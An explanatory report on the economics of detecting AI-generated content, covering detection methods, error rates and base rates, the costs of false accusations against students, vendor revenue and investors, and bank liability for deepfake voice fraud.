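# Do commercial incentives favour detecting AI-generated content or evading detection?

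## How AI-generated content is detected and how errors are counted

AI content detection means determining whether a person or an AI system produced a text, image, recording or video. It grew into a business after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and fluent machine-written prose became easy to produce. Companies such as Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai sell detectors, software that classifies content as AI-generated or human-made. Others sell humanizers, which rewrite AI-generated text so that detectors classify it as human. Humanizing is one form of evasion, which is any change to AI-generated content that makes a detector miss it. Some firms sell both products. Whether commercial incentives favour detection or evasion depends on who wants to know where content came from, who wants to hide it, how well the available methods work, and what counts as an error.

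### The parties

When a student asks a chatbot to write her history essay, she is the user and the company that runs the chatbot is the AI provider. She uploads the essay to the university's submission site, which is the platform, and her professor is the recipient. In other cases, the platform might be a social network, a review site or a music-streaming service, and the recipient is whoever reads or listens. The university may license software from a detector vendor, and the student may pay a humanizer vendor, such as StealthGPT, to rewrite the essay before she uploads it. A classmate who wrote her own essay is also involved, though not by choice, because the same detector checks her work.

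Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, trace the demand for detection to the recipient of a text, who wants assurance that students did their assignments or that real customers wrote the product reviews. They see this as an agency problem, because the person handing over the work knows how it was produced and the recipient cannot observe it. A professor, for example, has only the student's finished essay.

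### Three ways to detect

A detector that works from the content alone needs nobody's cooperation. For example, a professor can paste an essay into a website and receive a score. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) divides such detectors into trained classifiers and statistical methods, which need little or no training data.

The best-known statistical method measures how predictable the words are. Given the start of a sentence, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The detector runs the essay through such a model, notes the probability of each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

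log-perplexity = −(1/L) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_L)]

Here L is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ) is the probability of the i-th token given those before it. The perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of 1/2, and 20 if every token had a probability of 1/20. Developers train language models to minimise perplexity, so machine-written text tends to score low. Even small, old models can detect the difference, and *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, uses GPT-2 and its relatives to do so.

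However, human text can be highly predictable, and machine text can be surprising. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the example of the Declaration of Independence, which language models find highly predictable because it was in their training data. Hans and colleagues describe the opposite case. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, and the answer had a higher perplexity than the average human text, because the detector had no access to the prompt that explained the odd subject. To correct for this, their detector, Binoculars, divides the log-perplexity by a second number, which measures how surprising one language model's predictions on the same text are under a closely related model. A strange topic raises both numbers, so its effect on the ratio largely cancels out. The capybara passage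 scored 0.73, below the cut-off of 0.901 under which Binoculars labels a text as machine-made.

A trained classifier learns the difference between human and AI writing from examples. The vendor collects human writing from before ChatGPT and generates an AI counterpart to each piece. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) describes how to do this for a student essay, by asking a language model for a good title for the essay and then for a new essay with that title and about the same length. Without this matching, a neural network could separate the two sets by topic or length and learn nothing about style.

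Pangram started from a pool of about 28 million human documents. Emi and Spero found that most examples were so easy to classify that training soon stopped improving the network. So they ran an early version over the pool, generated AI counterparts to the human documents it wrongly flagged as AI, and trained it again. The method depends on a steady supply of new and varied data, because a classifier can fail on kinds of writing or AI models that were missing from its training set.

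The leading commercial products now belong to this trained family. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the company's own account of its detector, describes a deep-learning classifier trained on labelled human and AI texts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested the June 2026 versions of three leading products, still describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and "burstiness", the variation in predictability across a text.

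A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that the AI provider puts into content while generating it. In text, the signal is a pattern of word choices, and software with the right key tests whether that pattern is stronger than chance would produce. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) explain in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that because the provider planted the pattern deliberately, it is often possible to guarantee how rarely unmarked content will trigger a false alarm. Detectors that look for accidental traces of AI cannot easily offer this guarantee. But watermarking works only if the provider embeds the mark and lets others check for it. Google runs a public checker for its SynthID watermark, and OpenAI has launched one that reads SynthID along with other signals. If the student used a model on her own laptop, or a provider that does not watermark, the professor's check will not find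 a watermark.

Provenance metadata is a signed record of how a file was made, attached to the file. The main standard is Content Credentials, from an industry coalition called C2PA. The cryptographic signature lets anyone confirm that the record is intact without relying on a statistical guess. This method requires the most cooperation, because the software maker has to write the record, every platform along the way has to preserve and read it, and the user has to leave it in place. The record is easy to remove. Susser and colleagues observe that a missing record would be grounds for suspicion only if honest authors also attached records to their work. Few professors could insist on that today.

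Images, audio and video contain a lot of detail that people don't notice, so a provider can hide a strong watermark in them. Text is harder to watermark because every character is visible and each sentence has fewer equally good alternatives. Computer code has fewer still. Image, audio and video files can also carry metadata, whereas an essay loses its file's metadata when someone pastes it into a submission box. Detection of AI-generated text therefore relies most on detectors that analyse the content alone.

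### Counting the errors

Suppose the university tries out a detector on 100 essays that students wrote under supervision and 100 that a chatbot wrote. These invented results show how the counting works:

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human essays | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| AI essays | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that the detector wrongly flags, here 2%. The false negative rate is the share of AI-made items that it misses, here 10%. Each rate is calculated from only one kind of item, so it doesn't depend on how many of the other kind are tested.

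Both rates depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags an item. A lower threshold might catch 97 of the AI essays but flag 8 of the human ones, while a higher one might flag no human essays but catch only 70 of the AI ones. Vendors use different scoring scales, so one threshold cannot work for every detector. Jabarian and Imas found that the threshold that best separated human from AI-written Amazon reviews was 0.875 for GPTZero and 0.0077 for Pangram. They propose comparing detectors by a policy cap instead. The buyer sets the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within that limit, and counts the AI texts each one misses.

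Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single number that doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. With 100 AI essays and 100 human essays, there are 10,000 possible pairs of one AI and one human essay, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the AI essay scores higher. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

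AUROC can make a detector look better than it is. If 10 of 100 human essays score above every AI essay and the other 90 score below every AI essay, the AUROC is 0.90, but any threshold that catches an AI essay also flags at least 10% of the human essays. Hans and colleagues found that AUROC often had little relation to the share of AI text a detector caught when false positives were kept below 1%, so they prefer to report the detection rate at a very low false positive rate.

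The professor can't tell from these measures alone how likely it is that a flagged essay came from a chatbot. She also needs the base rate, the share of checked items that are AI-made. In the trial it was 50%, and only 2 of the 92 flags were wrong. If the same detector checked 1,000 essays of which 50 were AI-made, it would catch 45 of those and flag 19 of the 950 human essays, so about 30% of its flags would be false. If only 10 of the 1,000 were AI-made, roughly two flags in three would be false. Emi and Spero used this reasoning against a competitor whose false positive rate on their benchmark was 9.24%, arguing that where people write most of the documents, most of the flagged documents will be human-written.

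The base rate of AI-generated text varies enormously with the setting. For the open web, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran 490,000 English-language pages from 2021 to 2026 through Open Pangram, a freely available detector. In the sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and those may not be typical. In the 2026 samples, the share was much higher on commercial sites than on official or academic ones, at about 10% on .com addresses, 4.6% on .org, and about 1% on .edu and .gov.

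In the same data, Open Pangram also flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, most of them from before ChatGPT existed. Pew Research Center treats these as probably including misclassified human pages. A flag therefore meant very little in those early samples, when few pages were AI-generated. If the detector still errs on 1% of human pages, false positives make up about 0.9 of the 10 percentage points flagged in July 2026, or one flagged page in eleven. That is tolerable for estimating a trend but would be a poor basis for accusing the owner of any one page.

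### AI-assisted text

Pew's figure combines pages that AI wrote with pages that it substantially edited, and the two are hard to separate. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the writing requests asked for changes to text that the user had supplied. Text that a person wrote and AI then edited or polished is called AI-assisted. When a student and a chatbot write separate paragraphs, there is a boundary to find, but when the chatbot rephrases every sentence of the student's essay, no sentence belongs to either of them alone. Thai and colleagues therefore trained a model to estimate how much AI had changed a text instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict.

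Even a sliding scale can give different kinds of editing the same score. *MixDetect* (2026) treats the overall amount of editing as its scope multiplied by its intensity, so light corrections throughout an essay can score the same as a heavy rewrite of one paragraph. Edited text also has different stylistic features from generated text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared human and AI-generated documents with 273,420 AI-edited ones. Wholly generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and spread its word use more evenly. Editing raised variety only slightly and made word use less even. A detector trained only on essays that a chatbot wrote from scratch may therefore work poorly on essays that a chatbot edited.

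The evidence doesn't settle what counts as AI-generated text, so vendors have to define it. GPTZero returns one of three verdicts, Human, AI or Mixed. Adam and colleagues added the third because a score of "50% AI" could mean either that AI certainly wrote half the essay or that there is a 50% chance it wrote all of it. They classify human text that AI has polished as AI. A professor who allows AI proofreading but bans generated essays would consider that verdict a false positive, although it is correct by GPTZero's definition.

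A detector's measured error rate depends partly on how testers count "Mixed" verdicts. Epoch AI tested detectors on AI-written passages that imitated particular authors, and it counted "Mixed" as a miss. Pangram's false negative rate was 10.1% under this rule, but would have been 6.1% if "Mixed" had counted as a catch.

In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) measured how much detectors' error rates depend on the definition of AI text. They had 99 people write in an editor that logged every change and every request to a chatbot, then labelled the same texts under several rules. Under one rule, a sentence counted as AI if at least half of its words came from the chatbot. GPTZero wrongly flagged 18% of the sentences that did not count as AI, and Pangram 34%. Another rule, which resembled many university policies, excused AI sentences that came from a request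 to polish the language. The false positive rates rose to 54% for GPTZero and 60% for Pangram. Under such a rule, whether help is permitted depends on the student's prompt, which the finished essay does not contain.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools can partly avoid this problem by setting a strict cap on false positives. Lightly assisted essays are then unlikely to be flagged, but schools have to accept that more of the wholly AI-generated essays will go undetected.

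## What a wrong verdict costs and who bears it

Whether a strict cap on false positives makes sense for a school depends on how much harm each kind of error does and to whom.

### When a flag does more good than harm

Let p be the probability that a chatbot wrote a particular essay, given the detector's score and everything else the professor knows. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If she flags the essay, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting the essay pass has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

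flag only if p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, she should flag any essay that is more likely than not to be AI-generated. Most people would consider a false accusation worse than a miss. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told Bloomberg that the company treats false alarms as ten times worse than misses, according to Stanciuc's *AI detector Pangram raises $50M from a16z, months after a $9M round* (2026). With those weights, she should flag an essay only if the probability that it is AI-generated is above 10/11, or about 91%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How This Small Startup Achieved a Near-Perfect Record Against AI Slop* likens this caution to the jurist William Blackstone's 1765 principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

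A detector's score is not the same thing as p, which also depends on the base rate. To decide whether to use a detector at all, the school needs the average cost over everything it checks:

expected cost per essay = base rate × C_FN × false negative rate + (1 − base rate) × C_FP × false positive rate

Suppose the school checks 10,000 essays and acts on every flag. The detector flags 90% of AI-generated essays and 1% of human-written ones. A miss does 1 unit of harm and a false alarm does 10. Without a detector, every AI-generated essay is a miss.

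| AI-made essays | False positive rate | AI essays caught | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Total cost with detector | Total cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1% | 1,800 | 80 | 4% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 200 (2%) | 1% | 180 | 98 | 35% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 200 (2%) | 0.01% | 180 | 1 | 0.5% | 30 | 200 |

If a fifth of the essays are AI-generated, using the detector halves the total harm compared with not checking. If only 2% are, using it results in five times as much harm as not checking, because only 65% of its flags are correct and it needs 91% to break even. Lowering the false positive rate to 1 in 10,000 would make the detector worth using even at 2%, provided it still catches 90% of the AI-generated essays.

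Pangram advertises an error rate of one in 10,000, but Stanciuc notes that no one has checked it independently. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer Freddie deBoer reports that he has little trouble writing passages that Pangram wrongly flags as AI-generated. His result is compatible with a very low error rate on ordinary writing.

Small false-positive rates also add up over a degree. If a student hands in 40 essays and each has an independent 1% chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is 33%. If the chance per essay is 1 in 10,000, it is 0.4%. Real errors are probably less evenly spread, because a student whose natural style triggers the detector once is likely to trigger it again. Fewer students would then be falsely flagged, but some would be flagged several times.

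### Choosing the tolerated error first

Few schools know what share of submitted work is AI-generated, and fewer could quantify the harm from a damaged reputation. Under the policy cap that Jabarian and Imas propose, every detector has to meet a set limit on false positives, so a school can compare products without either figure.

The school still has to pick the cap, and the cost formula shows what a sensible one would be. Using a detector beats using none only while

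false positive rate < (base rate × detection rate × C_FN) / ((1 − base rate) × C_FP)

If a false alarm is ten times as harmful as a miss and a detector catches 90% of AI-made essays, a school where a fifth of the essays are AI-made can accept a false-positive rate of up to 2.25%. At a school where 2% are AI-made, the limit is 0.18%. Jabarian and Imas treat a false-positive rate of 0.5% as a stringent cap, and Pangram was the only detector in their test that could meet it without missing many more AI texts. That cap would be strict enough for the first school but not for the second.

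They also tried capping the false positive rate at 0.01%, but their test was too small to verify it. The test contained 1,992 human passages, so a single false positive would have meant a rate of 0.05%. A buyer who wants to confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000 has to test a detector on tens of thousands of human texts.

### Who pays for each error

The formula adds up all the costs, but a buyer has reason to count only its own. Suppose a false alarm costs 10 units, of which the university bears 1 and the student 9, while a miss costs 1 unit, all borne by the university. Counting only its own costs, the university would set its cut-off at 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, instead of 91%. It would then gain by acting on flags that are wrong four times in ten. The student's 9 units are an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the purchase. Buyers in this position demand less caution than they would if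 they bore all the costs, so vendors have less reason to supply it.

The size of the distortion depends on how the buyer's share of the harm from false alarms compares with its share of the harm from misses. In education, the university bears little of either. Undetected AI use harms classmates who did their own work and employers who later rely on the degree, while a false alarm harms the accused student. Dataconomy describes a university that accused students largely on the basis of reports from Turnitin, a company whose software checks student work for plagiarism and AI use. Some students handed over private data to defend themselves because they could not risk having to repeat a unit, and at least one of the accused, a paramedic student, had done nothing wrong. The university lost mainly staff time. Because a university has so little at stake, its cut-off for flagging work may depend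 on whether it hears more complaints about cheating or about wrongful accusations.

When a detector misses AI-generated text, more of the harm falls on the publisher, because its name is on the book when readers find out. If the publisher drops a book over a false alarm, it loses one title, but the author may lose a career. Requarth's *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* recounts that Pangram flagged the novel *Shy Girl*, which Hachette cancelled. Authors can at least respond publicly. When Pangram flagged a Berkeley professor's op-ed as partly AI in August 2026, she replied that she had used AI only for editing, according to Stanciuc.

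Job applicants seldom get a chance to contest a wrong verdict. An employer can reject an application without giving a reason, so neither side learns of the error. The closest evidence comes from university admissions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied a master's programme that banned AI but did not run essays through a detector or accuse these applicants of using AI. In the 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, after adjusting for about 400 applicant characteristics.

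Isley and colleagues also gave five admissions officers a set of 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. The officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers accounted for the essays' quality and GPTZero's verdict. Their suspicions were often wrong, as GPTZero classified only 68% of the essays they judged more likely AI than human as AI. This is an argument for detectors, because readers without a detector still act on their suspicions, and they make more errors than a good detector would.

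Bank fraud differs from all of these cases. Suppose a bank screens phone calls for cloned voices, which a fraudster could use to authorise a transfer. If the detector stops a genuine customer, the bank can ring back on a number it already holds. If that costs $5 in time and annoyance and a missed fraud costs $5,000, the cut-off is 5/5,005, so the bank should check any call with more than about a 0.1% chance of being fake. The bank also bears much of both costs, because annoyed customers can leave and it may have to refund stolen money, depending on the law and the type of payment. Its private cut-off should therefore be closer to the one that is best for everyone than in the other cases.

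### Why vendors might be careful anyway

Vendors have their own reasons to avoid false alarms, whatever their customers pay for. Spero (2025), in *What happens when an AI detector makes a mistake?*, writes that many teachers hesitate to use detectors because they worry about mistakes, so a reputation for caution helps to sell the product. Scandals about detectors are also mostly about false alarms, because students who are wrongly flagged know it and have every reason to say so, while those whose chatbot essays get through keep quiet. Pangram's ten-to-one weighting therefore makes commercial sense, even though the harm from false alarms falls on students.

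This pressure is real but weak, because a guilty student would protest in the same words as an innocent one, and the professor usually cannot tell them apart. Vendors can also protect themselves in ways that cost less than improving the product. Turnitin warns on its website that a university should not use its AI detector as the sole basis for action against a student. This is sound advice, because the chance that a flag is correct depends partly on the base rate of AI use, but it also leaves the university responsible for the outcome.

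### Accused students in court

Lawsuits could make false alarms expensive for the buyer, and several students have sued. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after working on it with a tutor from a university support programme. His professor gave it a zero and reported him, citing a Turnitin score of 100% AI. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave a 0% chance of AI authorship. Adelphi ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal.

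Justice Marber's ruling in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026) annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to expunge it from Newby's record. Marber held that a later email from the professor had undermined the accusation, that Adelphi had failed to consider the two results in Newby's favour, and that an appeal meant little when the official who issued the finding also decided it. The ruling did not address how accurate Turnitin is. Newsday reported that Newby's family felt it had "no choice" but to sue. The court did not grant his request for repayment of his tuition and costs, so even a student who wins can be left with much of the cost of a false alarm.

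Other disputes have gone less far or remain open. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student won an appeal after receiving an F over supposedly AI-generated assignments. A French-born executive MBA student sued Yale in February 2025. He alleges, among other things, that Yale pushed him towards a false confession and discriminated against him as a non-native speaker of English, according to Sever (2026) in *When the Algorithm Is Wrong*. A University of Michigan student has also sued over what she calls a false accusation, but Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports that she cannot do so anonymously. Without anonymity, an innocent student who goes to court also faces publicity.

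Universities have won cases too. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuit Myths* cites the University of Minnesota, where a state appeals court upheld a student's expulsion, and argues that results have turned on whether the school gave the student a fair process. In *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, the law firm Steptoe similarly advises universities to let students challenge a detector's reliability and not to treat its output as decisive. A university can therefore reduce its legal risk by holding better hearings without changing its detector. Hearings protect innocent students and make each flag more expensive for the university, which gives it some reason to want fewer false flags. But the students at Adelphi, Yale and Michigan all sued the university, so the vendor is affected only if its customers demand a lower error rate or stop using detectors, as some universities have.

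### Non-native writers

A detector's average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of writers. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English-language test, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The average false positive rate was 61.3% for the TOEFL essays and 5.1% for the American ones, and the seven detectors unanimously misclassified about a fifth of the TOEFL essays. Writers with a small vocabulary choose more predictable words, so their text has low perplexity, which many early detectors used as a sign of AI. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that the detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices sound more native.

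That influential result does not hold for every language or detector. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) repeated the comparison in Czech and found that non-native writers' essays had higher perplexity than native pupils'. Grammatical mistakes make text less predictable, and in Czech, which has complicated word endings, this outweighed the effect of a small vocabulary. None of the three kinds of detector they tested, one of them commercial, showed systematic bias against non-native writers.

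Isley and colleagues have the most direct evidence on current commercial detectors in English. They checked applications to a competitive American master's programme from before ChatGPT's release, each with several essays. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay with high confidence for 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram wrongly flagged at least one for 0.3%. The researchers found no sign of a higher rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. These applicants probably write better English than most learners, so the result may not hold for beginners.

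Free detectors can still be very inaccurate. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native speakers between 2018 and 2022. Binoculars flagged almost none of them as AI-generated. A detector based on the RoBERTa language model flagged 93%, and one that uses only how highly a language model ranks each word flagged all of them. The study included no native writers, so it can't show whether these tools wrongly flag non-native writers more often than native ones. It does show that style affects the results. After professional editors polished the manuscripts, MAGE's false positive rate fell from 17% to 8%, while Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 25% to 32%.

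The evidence about autistic writers like Newby is weaker. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts and found that a detector flagged 1.9% of those from autism forums and 1.5% of those from similar general forums. The gap was statistically significant but small, and the detector dates from 2019.

The better commercial detectors are now less likely to flag non-native writers for their own prose than for the help they get with it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 research abstracts published between 2013 and 2015, and neither flagged any of them. After a language model improved the prose of each abstract, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The model's instructions allowed more than grammar correction, so schools would differ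 on whether these edits count as cheating.

International students are likely to have the greatest need for AI to polish their writing. Isley and colleagues studied the 2025 admissions cycle of a programme that banned AI entirely. GPTZero classified at least one essay as AI-written for 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. At a school that allows AI to polish a student's own text, a detector could still lead to more false accusations against international students, even if it treats everyone's unaided writing alike.

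## Who pays for detection

How much a buyer will pay for a detector depends mainly on how much of the harm from missed fakes falls on the buyer. A bank tricked by a cloned voice into transferring money may lose it the same day, while a university that gives a good grade to a chatbot's essay loses almost nothing that year. Even so, education was the first large market for detectors, and most published figures on the industry come from companies that started there.

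### Vendors' revenue and investors

GPTZero has $30 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, and more than 20 million registered users, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet*. That is about $1.50 a year per user, so most evidently use the free version. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that GPTZero's recurring revenue grew from $6.8 million at the end of 2024 to $16 million in April 2025, according to Asplund in *$16M/year Norton AntiVirus for AI text*. The company had raised only $13.5 million from investors when Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, agreed to buy it in June 2026.

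Turnitin is much bigger, with 2024 revenue that Sacra estimates at $203 million, up 10% from 2023. But this covers all its products, including the plagiarism checker that most of its customers bought first. Turnitin added AI detection to contracts that universities already had, so its total revenue is a poor guide to what they would pay for detection alone.

Pangram's published figures are about investment. It raised $2.7 million in June 2025 and $9 million in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pangram Labs raises $9M to launch more accurate AI detection* (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led another round of $50 million in December 2026. Stanciuc cites press reports that valued the company at about $50 million in July and $250 million in December. This fivefold rise reflects what investors expect detection to earn, which may be very different from what it earns now.

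Some of these investors also fund the companies whose output Pangram detects. Menlo Ventures led the July round and joined the December one, and its *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* lists Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among the companies it has backed. Menlo also finances a $100 million fund, launched with Anthropic, for start-ups that build on Anthropic's technology. Faisal (2026) reports in *Pangram Raises $50 Million From Andreessen Horowitz* that this fund led Pangram's July round. Heer (2026) objects in *Pangram Announces a Round of Fundraising Led by Andreessen Horowitz* that the same firms profit from both AI and the solution to the problems it creates.

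Backing detection is a sensible hedge for the investors, because the more AI-generated text there is, the more people want to identify it. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, made roughly that case in a Pangram press release (2026), arguing that language models make text almost free to produce but very hard to trust. But a share in a $9 million round is small beside a $100 million fund, so if reliable detection ever reduced the demand for AI writing, investors with money in both would have more to lose on the AI side.

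### Why universities buy

Undetected AI use does a university little direct harm, so the demand for detection comes largely from its teaching staff. Undark's *In California, Colleges Pay a Steep Price for Faulty AI Detectors* (2025), an investigation by the news organisations CalMatters and The Markup, found that professors wanted to discourage students from using ChatGPT and to catch those who did. Administrators buy the software on their behalf. Several administrators the reporters interviewed defended their institutions' licences but did not use Turnitin in the courses they taught.

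The reporters obtained purchase records showing that 57 Californian institutions had spent more than $15 million on Turnitin, mostly over the previous three to seven years. The California State University system paid over $1.1 million in 2025, including $163,000, or about 15%, for AI detection. This add-on is a small expense for a large university system, and it may be easier to approve than a new contract with a company that sells only detection.

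Bundling also affects how often people use the product. Once a college connects Turnitin to the website where students hand in work, Turnitin scans every assignment by default. Wendy Brill-Wynkoop, a photography professor at College of the Canyons near Los Angeles, had largely stopped using Turnitin because she could paste a suspicious phrase into Google. She started reading its reports again when they appeared next to her students' papers. Her college paid less than $6,500 for the software in 2005 and almost $47,000 in 2025.

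GPTZero grew by signing up individual teachers and then selling to their employers. Asplund gives prices starting at $15 a month for 150,000 words and describes a deal with the American Federation of Teachers that gave 1.7 million educators access. Students use detectors too. One student told reporters that he now runs everything through two checkers before handing it in, after Turnitin flagged an essay he had cleaned up with Grammarly.

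### Publishers, recruiters and AI developers

A publisher has a more direct reason to pay, because it can lose an advance, a print run and its reputation if it misses AI-generated text. It also handles far fewer texts than a university, so it can afford a high price per check. Pangram's customers include PubShield, which scans manuscripts for AI use and plagiarism, and NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). Pangram's *AI Detector* also lists HARO, a service that connects journalists with people to quote. A journalist who quotes a chatbot's answer as an expert's opinion may have to publish a correction.

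A newspaper that saves money by using AI has little reason to pay for a tool that would reveal it. CJR describes a University of Maryland study that ran 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers through Pangram and found AI text in more than 9% of the articles. Some of those newspapers may have approved the use of AI.

For academic journals and conferences, the most embarrassing paper to accept is one with invented references. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells both an AI detector and a citation checker, reported more than 100 such references in papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, but an editor has to take a detector's score on trust. An editor may therefore find a citation checker more useful than a detector, even though the checker would miss an AI-written paper with real references.

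Websites that publish their users' writing buy AI detection because people have less reason to visit if they can get the same material directly from a chatbot. Quora, a question-and-answer site, bans AI-generated answers and runs most submissions through Pangram's detector, according to TBPN Digest's *Pangram Labs' AI slop detector goes viral* (2026).

Recruiters have less reason to pay for detection. Asplund names CV and cover letter screening as a market GPTZero could enter. An employer that misses an AI-written cover letter may waste an hour interviewing an unsuitable person, or may find an excellent candidate who dislikes writing cover letters. It can also replace the cover letter with a supervised test, and would learn more about the applicant that way than from a detector. Both facts limit what it would pay, unless it is hiring writers and wants to see how they write unaided.

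Another market Asplund lists is AI developers, who could use detectors to keep machine-written text out of their training data. A single error hardly matters to them, because one missed AI page among billions has no noticeable effect, and if the detector discards a human page by mistake, there are plenty of others. A developer can therefore use a fairly inaccurate detector with a low threshold, but it needs a very low price per word. At GPTZero's entry price of $15 for 150,000 words, checking a trillion words would cost $100 million. A developer would negotiate a bulk discount or, more likely, train its own classifier. Developers also deliberately train models on AI-generated text, so they may care more about the quality of a page than about who wrote it.

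### Deepfake fraud

A deepfake is an AI-generated imitation of a real person's voice or appearance. Deepfake fraud is the best test of whether people will pay for detection, because a buyer can lose its own money if it misses a single fake. Similarly, an insurer that accepts an AI-generated photograph of a dented car pays to repair damage that never happened.

In 2025 the FBI received over 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment scams made up $632 million of this. The FBI warned that the totals may be too low, and many victims presumably never learn that a voice or face was fake. But the totals cover every use of AI, including chatbots that write scam messages, so deepfakes account for only part of them.

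Much of this money belonged to individuals. Whether a bank has reason to prevent such losses depends on how much of them it must refund. Take the earlier example, in which a missed fraud costs $5,000 and ringing back a genuine customer costs $5. Suppose the bank receives a million calls a year, 100 of them from fraudsters using cloned voices, and a detector catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags about 5,000 genuine callers. The figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the rule about refunds:

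| Share of the loss the bank bears | Losses the detector saves the bank | Cost of false alarms | Most the bank should pay for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $400,000 | $25,000 | $375,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $25,000 | $175,000 |
| 5% | $20,000 | $25,000 | nothing |

The detector prevents $400,000 of fraud in every row, but the bank is better off without it if customers bear nearly all the losses.

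European law already makes the bank bear most of the loss, at least at first, when a criminal gets into an account without the customer's consent. A Polish bank refused to refund about €700 to a woman who had typed her login details into a fake banking site, arguing that she had been grossly negligent. In October 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it suspects gross negligence, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) explains that the bank may try to recover the money afterwards, but must then prove the negligence. A payment is also unauthorised when a fraudster makes it by ringing the bank with a clone of the customer's voice, so the bank both chooses whether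 to buy a detector and pays when the detector misses a clone.

Customers have had weaker legal protection when a fraudster tricks them into sending the money themselves. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund most victims of such fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The EU is moving in the same direction. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that its member states adopted a new payments regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that a European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. Under the regulation, banks would have 15 business days to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, subject to conditions. This refund may not cover a father who sends money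 to a clone of his daughter's voice, because the caller is not posing as his bank.

Some of the cost may pass to the websites where frauds begin. René Repasi, one of the Parliament's negotiators, is quoted in Agence Europe's *Payment services* as saying that online platforms will in certain cases have to reimburse banks that have refunded victims. Lewis Silkin's *European Parliament and Council agree new rules on payment services* (2025) notes that a similar charge on social media companies, debated in Britain, is hard to set fairly because enabling a fraud is different from committing one.

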